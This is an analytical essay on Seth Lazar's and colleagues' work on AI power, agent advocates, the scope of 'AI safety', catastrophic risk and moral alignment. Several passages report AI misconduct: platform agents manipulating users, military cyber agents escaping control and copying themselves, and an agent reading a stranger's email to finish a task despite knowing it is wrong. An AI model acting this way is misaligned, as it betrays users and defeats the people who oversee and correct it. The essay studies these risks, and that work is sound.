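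A "platform agent" would extend this power. If a customer asked it to find a holiday flat, it could favour owners who pay the platform, and the customer would get less and less practice at checking its choices. Existing recommendation systems mostly influence people statistically, with little effect on any one person. An agent that had handled someone's email, shopping and news for years would have a close friend's knowledge of that person, which would make manipulation easier and switching to another company harder. Technical alignment would not prevent this, because the platform could align the agent perfectly with its own rules.

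An "agent advocate" would act only for its user and run on the user's own device or in an encrypted private cloud. It could search every site for a flat, ignore advertising, block tracking and deal directly with the owner's agent. It could also merge feeds from several social networks, so users would lose less by leaving one.

To make this possible, Kapoor and colleagues want governments to fund computing power and capable models that platforms do not own, and to stop platforms from excluding independent agents. They also propose common technical standards, credentials that trace each agent to someone accountable for it, and clearing houses that monitor transactions for fraud and collusion.

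The proposal needs technical alignment to work, and Kapoor and colleagues concede that making an agent reliably loyal to its user is "far from solved". A company that sells advocates may also turn them into platform agents once it has enough customers. Kapoor and colleagues reply that agents can get round the network effects that defeated earlier attempts to decentralise the internet, and that small companies can build them without anyone's permission. But they expect platforms to obstruct such agents however they can, so the proposal still depends a good deal on regulators.

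The paper calls advocates a Pareto improvement on the default, meaning that they make some people better off and nobody worse off, provided that suitable safety and governance frameworks support them. This is doubtful, because building advocates could leave victims of fraud and cybercrime worse off. The paper lists both crimes among the uses of agents and accepts that building advocates may embolden the people who commit them.

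### How much should "AI safety" cover?

All this work treats threats to democracy as a safety issue, which some people think is a mistake. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about extinction from AI for more than a decade, told Albergotti that preventing extinction and making banks' lending software fair are different problems and should have different names. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute also wanted people to be more precise about their concerns.

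The second half of the objection is political. Someone at a meeting of the White House's AI advisory committee feared that if safety came to include disputes over content moderation, conservatives would dismiss all safety work, including work on bioweapons, as "woke AI". Albergotti shares the worry and compares a broad safety body to a workplace safety inspectorate that also had to retrain laid-off workers and cut carbon emissions.

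Nelson replied in the same article that safety had always had the broad meaning, and that Britain's AI Safety Institute was the one changing it. Nelson added that issues such as consumer fraud and the surveillance of workers had some support in both parties. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* supports Nelson's account of the history, noting that the 2022 White House Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights counted discrimination as a safety matter. This evidence is not entirely independent, because Nelson led the work on the Blueprint. Among people worried about extinction, though, "AI safety" had long meant catastrophic risk, so each side could fairly say that the other was changing the term's meaning.

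A better defence of the broad meaning appeals to usefulness rather than history. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, ask which definition would be most useful. They propose that a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from developing and deploying AI systems. This definition covers bias, privacy and private concentrations of power as well as terrorism and rogue agents. The boundary matters, they argue, because it affects what researchers read, whom they work with, and whom politicians treat as experts. With one field, people can compare efforts to reduce harm on their merits, without first sorting them into kinds.

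This answers Yudkowsky fairly well. Oncology and dentistry are both part of medicine, and people still tell them apart. Work in the same field also need not be done by the same agency, so the workplace comparison fails. Judging projects on their merits might even send more money to work on extinction. The political worry remains, because the best definition for researchers can still make it harder to pass a law. But the narrow meaning has political drawbacks too. Kasirzadeh (2025), in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, warns that talk of extinction can sound like science fiction to practical lawmakers and push aside engineers who are fixing today's systems.

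Some funders do not divide the field in this way. Lazar's CV lists several grants to work on these subjects, most of them from 2024:

| Funder | Amount (USD) | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Templeton World Charity Foundation | 999,886 | Social effects of language model agents |
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology | 500,000 | A toolkit for sociotechnical AI safety, deferred until Lazar's move to Johns Hopkins |
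| Survival and Flourishing DAF | 480,000 | Unrestricted support for MINT Lab's work on sociotechnical AI safety |
| OpenAI | 50,000 | A "moral conscience" for agents |

A DAF is a donor-advised fund, a charitable account whose donors recommend where the money goes. This one belongs to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which directs donations to organisations working on "humanity's long-term prospects for survival and flourishing". Its main donor is the philanthropist Jaan Tallinn. Its *SFF-2024 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* (2024) refers to AI as an extinction-level threat. The announcement also describes fairness and freedom as crucial to survival and warns of AI concentrating power.

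The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists a recommended $32,000 for the lab, with $480,000 in brackets. The $480,000 was apparently an expedited grant that one or more of the fund's volunteer grant-makers had already approved. In the same round the fund recommended more than $1.1 million for the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the extinction statement. The fund's undated page *SFF’s Speculation Grants Program* appears to list Lazar among those grant-makers, but it does not show whether Lazar had that role when the lab received its money. None of this is evidence that funding shaped Lazar's views, and the *Science* editorial and the essay on misuse came out before the 2024 grants.

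### Would there be a democracy left to protect?

People who fear extinction have a simpler objection, which is that if a misaligned superintelligence kills everyone, it does not matter who controlled it or whether anyone voted for it. On this view, because extinction is final, researchers should first make sure that people survive. *Safe AI and moral AI*, written during a philosophy fellowship at the Center for AI Safety, makes the related argument that avoiding large-scale harm should take priority over making AI behave morally when the two conflict.

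Lazar and Pascal say that technical alignment is insufficient, not that it is unnecessary, so showing that it is needed does not refute them. They describe some of the extinction scenarios as "compelling". Survivors may also be unable to recover if they depend on a system that runs everything and have forgotten how to run things themselves.

Preventing extinction and protecting self-government conflict over open models, which anyone can download and run. Kapoor and colleagues think such models are probably essential, because a company that can withdraw a model has power over everyone who depends on it. But nobody can withdraw an open model that turns out to be dangerous. Someone who thinks the next generation of models could escape human control will want a company or a government to be able to switch them off, and will accept the resulting concentration of power. Kapoor and colleagues ask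 for safety standards but do not say at what level of capability a model becomes too dangerous to release.

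## How Lazar's view of advanced AI changed, 2024 to 2026

In the first half of 2024, Lazar lectured on catastrophic AI risk in several places, including Purdue University and the University of Hong Kong. The lecture separates the dangers of existing AI systems, and of gradual improvements to them, from those that will arise only after a major scientific breakthrough. *What, if Anything, Should We Do, Now, About Catastrophic AI Risk?* (Lazar, 2024) puts existing systems first because people have to understand a technology before they can reduce its risks without giving up too much, not because more is at stake.

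The 2023 essay had argued mainly from urgency. The lecture gives a different reason not to rank risks by expected harm alone, which is that work on a better-understood risk may prevent more harm. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose risk A has a 5 per cent chance of causing 100 units of harm and risk B has a 1 per cent chance of causing 10,000. The expected harm is 5 units from A and 100 from B. If people understand A well enough that a year's work would halve it, that work prevents 2.5 units of expected harm. If the same work would cut B by only 0.1 per cent, because nobody knows what the dangerous system will look like, it prevents 0.1 units. B should come first if the work would cut it by more than 2.5 per cent.

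The ranking therefore depends on tractability, meaning how much a given effort reduces the risk. Someone who disagrees with Lazar has to show that early work on B does some good, not just that B would be terrible.

This argument has a timing problem. If the breakthrough brings understanding and danger in the same month, people who waited to understand the technology will have no time to use what they learn. Lazar's answer is to build resilient institutions and research communities that can adapt as knowledge grows. That would help much more with a few years' warning than with a few weeks'. The argument also depends heavily on what counts as a breakthrough rather than gradual improvement, and Lazar's view of that changed a great deal over the next two years.

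### Catastrophe without a breakthrough

In *Frontier AI Ethics* (2024), Lazar complained that arguments for extinction risk from AI often rest on a priori claims, which are reached by reasoning alone. The main one is that machine intelligence has no upper limit in principle. Advocates then extrapolate from the last few years of progress. Lazar found them too often vague about whether the danger would come from existing systems and their close successors or from an advance nobody had yet made.

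The complaint is fair, since nobody can predict what the next model will do from the lack of a limit in principle. But the weakness of that argument for a danger isn't evidence that AI is safe.

In the same essay, Lazar conceded that language model agents might soon make it possible to build autonomous cyberattackers more dangerous to digital infrastructure than anything before them. Lazar wrote that "it would be pretty catastrophic", even though it would not be the rogue AI of science fiction, and that it required no breakthrough.

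Dubber and Lazar (2025) made the concession their thesis in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*. They argue that states have reasons to build fully autonomous agents for cyberwarfare and could lose control of them. Unlike a rogue tank, which runs out of fuel, software can copy itself and keep going. Their idea of a catastrophe draws on the legal scholar Richard Posner, who ranks the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami among the least severe catastrophes.

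They want governments to keep such weapons away from rogue actors, to research AI defences that could weaken an escaped agent, and to give critical infrastructure analogue backups. They also criticise AI safety researchers for showing that a loss of control is conceivable while giving little guidance on what to do about it. Their own proposals give more guidance. For example, a water company can install valves that staff can turn by hand. These will help against a rogue agent, a foreign army or a criminal gang, but would do little against a superintelligence set on killing everyone.

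### When is it worth looking ahead?

By April 2025 Lazar was defending speculation about future AI, within limits. He wrote *Anticipatory AI Ethics* for the Knight Institute, a free-speech institute at Columbia University that he was advising. The paper is about "anticipatory ethics", which means identifying a new technology's ethical problems early enough to change its design.

Lazar begins with objections to this kind of work. He thinks the most compelling is that it slips into technological determinism, the belief that one can reliably predict the overall outcome of a technology from its internal properties alone. Lazar says that much of the theory of existential risk is explicitly deterministic. Some of its proponents think a superintelligence will end human life unless some profound discovery comes first, and that they can know this without knowing anything about the world that receives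 it. Lazar makes the same charge against people who predicted that synthetic media would destroy democracy on its own, or that recommendation algorithms were bound to trap everyone in filter bubbles.

Some people who fear extinction would accept the description but deny that it is a fault, because anyone can predict that a grandmaster will beat a beginner without knowing which opening they will play. But chess gives both players the same pieces. An AI system starts out on a company's computers, with whatever access people have given it, and those facts affect whether it ever gets into a position to win. The determinist has to assume a system so capable that none of this matters, and the two sides disagree about that assumption.

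Lazar cites discrimination by machine learning as a case where foresight worked. Researchers warned early that careless use of these systems would disadvantage minorities, proposed remedies, and argued against deploying the worst systems. The harm so far has been smaller than a reader of that literature might have feared, and Lazar credits the warnings. His explanation is plausible but hard to prove, and people who warned of extinction could likewise credit their warnings if AI never kills people on a large scale.

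Lazar thinks foresight is especially useful when a technology is advancing rapidly, discoveries could quickly reach the whole of society, the possible outcomes range from very good to very bad, and people have some influence over which one happens.

The outcomes Lazar mentions range from economic growth ten times faster than today's to cyberattacks so effective that no networked computer would be secure. To show how much influence people have over AI, Lazar compares it with medicine. An ethicist can advise on whether a new drug should go ahead but cannot adjust its side effects to suit human values, whereas the developers of an AI agent choose how it behaves. Lazar says that we have levers to pull, but on Lazar's own theory of power it matters a great deal who "we" are, and most of the levers belong to a handful of companies.

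### Why reasoning models mattered

The evidence for rapid progress includes a technical change that raised Lazar's estimate of what AI could become. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and Lazar had thought two features of this process might limit what such models could do.

First, the model uses the same amount of computation on every token, whether it is choosing the word that settles an argument or choosing between "a" and "the". Second, each new token depends on those before it, so a model that made an error early in a proof tended to build on it.

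Reasoning models changed this. Developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to teach it to work through hard problems before it answers. The model can then use more tokens, and so more computation, on harder questions, and can go back and choose differently when a line of thought fails. Earlier models could also write out their steps if a user asked, so the change was partly one of degree. Lazar concludes that two obstacles in principle have become much smaller, but not that returns will continue without limit. Lazar wrote that it was now hard to place any upper bound confidently on what the present approach would achieve.

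This claim was narrower than the one Lazar had criticised a year before, that intelligence has no limit, which is a claim about all possible machines. He was saying that nobody could tell where the limit of one known kind of machine lay, and he pointed to a mechanism as the reason. The practical implication is still similar, because systems that seemed in 2024 to need a breakthrough might now arrive through gradual improvement.

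### How quickly does AI spread?

Lazar concedes that the speed of deployment is open to dispute. Two regular co-authors, Narayanan and Kapoor, dispute it in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which the Knight Institute also published. They note that frontier research on any technology often takes a long time to turn into products and services. If that holds for AI, societies have more time to wait and see.

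Lazar replies that the means of distributing new models already exist. Every sector depends on software from companies that conduct or finance frontier research, so a new model can reach billions of people through an ordinary update. OpenAI already had 400 million users. Google's founders took about five years to bring their doctoral research on ranking web pages to hundreds of millions of people. By 2010, research on predicting clicks could go from a conference to 700 million Facebook users within months. Start-ups were also building products around models that did not exist yet.

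These examples show how fast a model can become available, which is different from how fast it changes an industry. A hospital may get a better model overnight but take years to settle who is liable for its mistakes. Lazar allows for this by predicting a "jagged frontier", with slow adoption in some fields and almost instant adoption in others.

For catastrophic risk, availability may matter most. An attacker who wants to shut down a power grid does not have to wait for hospitals and law firms to reorganise. Lazar later argued, similarly, that institutions too rigid to adapt will block many of AI's benefits without slowing its most serious risks.

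### The technological horizon

Lazar thinks people can usefully look ahead only as far as the technological horizon, the boundary of the possible worlds they can reasonably understand from what they know about AI now and about their present social, political and economic structures. Within that boundary, Lazar asks what hazards and opportunities would arise if plausible extensions of today's systems gained certain abilities and arrived in a world much like this one. Lazar does not ask what will happen overall.

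If an AI agent learns to hold a convincing telephone conversation in anyone's voice while some banks still identify customers by voice, criminals could use it to impersonate customers and steal their money. The banks can recognize this hazard without forecasting how much would be stolen, and can change their checks before the first theft.

Lazar's example is language model agents. They might remain too unreliable for serious work for years, match a competent person at nearly every computer task, or far exceed people at all of them. An ethicist can ask what would follow in each case without predicting which will happen.

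Lazar uses the term "transformative AI" for AI that rapidly and radically changes almost every sector of society and has unprecedented capabilities that are hard to foresee in detail. He suspects that it falls within the foreseeable future, even though predicting its effects might seem as hopeless as predicting what the world would look like after someone asked a genie for infinite wishes. He agrees that trying to look beyond the foreseeable future is probably a bad strategy in general.

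Lazar sees a non-trivial chance that someone will develop transformative AI within a decade. If so, he thinks, its architecture will probably be substantially similar to that of existing systems, much as DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 resembles OpenAI's much older GPT-2. Today's frontier companies will most likely build it, so people can already influence its development. The world it enters will be broadly familiar, because large social structures are comparatively stable.

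The comparison with GPT-2 also counts against Lazar. Someone who understood that model perfectly in 2019 would not have guessed that a system with a similar architecture would solve competition mathematics problems six years later. People can use their knowledge of a familiar architecture to work out where to intervene, but it helps them much less in predicting what the system will be able to do.

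Lazar's later writing is one reason the assumption of stability looks even weaker. In September 2025, Lazar and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, wrote that democracies were weaker than they had been for decades (Lazar 2025). MINT Lab now describes the institutions that have protected freedom and equality for 250 years as "in freefall". If that is right, half of what the horizon holds fixed is changing. Lazar could reply that people can plan for a failing institution if they know how it is failing.

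Lazar suggests several ways of working on transformative AI despite these difficulties. The most cautious is to take an AI company's stated aim and ask what it leaves out. For instance, a company that wants to build "safe" superintelligence but has no plan for democratic control has overlooked the problem that Lazar and Pascal raised in 2024.

A bolder approach is to look for assumptions in existing political theories that would no longer hold. Most of these theories assume that people have roughly equal abilities and depend on one another. Software agents might be able to split, merge and copy themselves. If such agents ever counted as persons, a candidate could get more votes under "one person, one vote" by paying for computers to run more copies. A still more ambitious approach would be to build a political theory for that future world. Lazar thinks anyone who tries this should explain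 step by step how society would get there from here, rather than simply imagine the result.

### Does the future distract from the present?

The Knight Institute essay also returns to an argument from 2023. Lazar rejects as "wrong on every level" the complaint that attention is zero-sum and that work on future risks therefore distracts from current harms. He argues that the attention a cause attracts depends partly on political skill, and that whether one cause helps or hurts another is an empirical question that nobody can settle by reasoning alone. He also calls it irrational to dismiss out of hand the possibility that future risks are morally more serious than present ones.

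The first two points do not quite support the verdict. If the question is empirical, the complaint may be true in some places, such as a small agency with ten inspectors.

This does not contradict the essay Lazar and colleagues wrote in May 2023, because they did not say that attention was zero-sum. But they did think other AI risks were much more urgent than extinction. By 2025 Lazar was telling researchers to look to the horizon "and not focus only on current harms".

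Lazar kept one complaint from the *Science* editorial he wrote with Nelson, that people who think only about the worst outcome have no advice for the likelier worlds in which humanity survives but society changes permanently. He adds that if nobody manages the lesser dangers, extinction "might come as a blessed relief" to whoever is left.

### "AGI might kill us all"

Lazar's talk on MINT Lab's work, *Navigating the AGI Reckoning*, is undated, but it refers to the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, and an archived copy dates from September. In the talk, Lazar says that AGI might kill us all. "We are living in sci-fi," he says, and he tells the audience not to play down the risk just because it sounds like science fiction.

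Lazar had come to think that AGI was close. In the talk, Lazar said that anyone shown the coding agents Codex and Claude Code in 2022 would have called them AGI, although agents still had defects in memory and creativity. Lazar also saw surprisingly few barriers left between AI that does science and an autonomous superintelligence. Such a system might be beyond current architectures, but Lazar would not bet against it. In the 2024 lecture, by contrast, the gravest dangers depended on a breakthrough. In October, Weinberg (2026), in *New*, a notice on the philosophy site Daily Nous, quoted Lazar on a problem for Lazar's own field: AI systems could now produce a superficially plausible philosophy paper in one attempt.

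Lazar does not estimate the probability of extinction. He describes preventing it through governance as "totally feasible" but "likely to be stuffed up", because it mostly takes implementation and political will. Failed precautions would not necessarily lead to extinction, since people could still be lucky. Prevention could also be feasible without anyone knowing how to make a superintelligence safe, because a government can in principle stop a company from building one.

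Lazar finds the governance of extinction risk "not so interesting" for a philosopher, so the lab mostly studies what happens if AGI does not kill everyone. This focus is based on where philosophers can contribute, and is weak evidence of how large the danger is.

Lazar is also blunter about "normal technology" in the talk, calling it "not remotely plausible" to describe AI itself that way, because nothing else has come close to giving dead matter something like a mind. But Lazar agrees that social and human factors will help determine AI's effects, as they do with any technology. So Lazar and the two co-authors still reject determinism, but they disagree about how unusual AI is and how long societies can safely wait.

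### Teaching machines to respond to moral reasons

In the talk, Lazar makes an exception for technical alignment, calling it "very interesting". Lazar was already interested in it when writing *Frontier AI Ethics*, and asked ChatGPT to imagine that it was an assistance robot watching a woman leave a supermarket with several bags while reaching for a small child's hand. ChatGPT replied that she might struggle to hold on to both. It said it would rather carry the shopping than hold the child's hand, because holding the child's hand could make the woman or the child uncomfortable, and that it would respect her wishes if she refused help.

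This was one anecdote, but Lazar saw a use for the skill. People have long feared that an AI system would pursue a badly specified goal whatever the consequences. An agent that has moral concepts can follow an instruction to pursue its goal only if the consequences are reasonable, and to check with someone when it is unsure.

By 2026 Lazar thought that language models analysed individual moral problems at least as well as human experts. MINT Lab had meanwhile published papers on how to test this ability, arguing that a test should examine a model's reasoning as well as its verdict. In the talk, Lazar proposes that an AI system is aligned if it responds appropriately to the reasons that apply to it, and says that current systems fall short in three ways. A model's judgements on separate cases are not yet coherent as a whole. Agents break norms that they understand. For example, an agent might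 explain why reading a stranger's email is wrong and then read it to finish a task. Groups of agents may also behave badly even if each agent behaves well alone. Lazar hopes that training can reduce all three problems.

*Resolution (fka Sequent)*, which announces a new non-profit for alignment research, argues that experimental work at AI companies is unlikely to give anyone confidence in a superintelligent system before the companies train it. The same doubt applies to tests of moral competence. Even better tests may not be enough, because they can only examine models that already exist.

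Lazar's definition also differs from the usual idea that an aligned system does what its developer intends. An agent that responded to moral reasons would refuse a company's order to spy on union organisers. Somebody still has to decide which reasons count, and how much. In 2024 Lazar had warned that a model's power over its users is, on the face of it, illegitimate if it governs them through trade-offs that nobody can inspect or control.

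### The price of central control

In the talk, Lazar warns that powerful AI brings many risks, each of which gives governments a reason to centralise authority. By doing so, they might avoid the worst dangers of AGI but badly damage liberal democracy.

An agency that decided who could run powerful AI systems might come to control what people read, how they work and whom they can hire to dispute a tax bill. Defenders of strict control can point out that democracies put nuclear bombs and enriched uranium under tight central control and remained democracies, but uranium has few uses, so controlling it does not give a government that wider power.

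Lazar would prefer a decentralised economy of agents, in which agent advocates defend their users' rights. Lazar also wants people to ask first whether anyone should build AGI, and thinks this question has had more attention since a public backlash against AI began. Someone would have to enforce a decision not to build it, and an advocate that works for its own user cannot stop a determined developer in another country.
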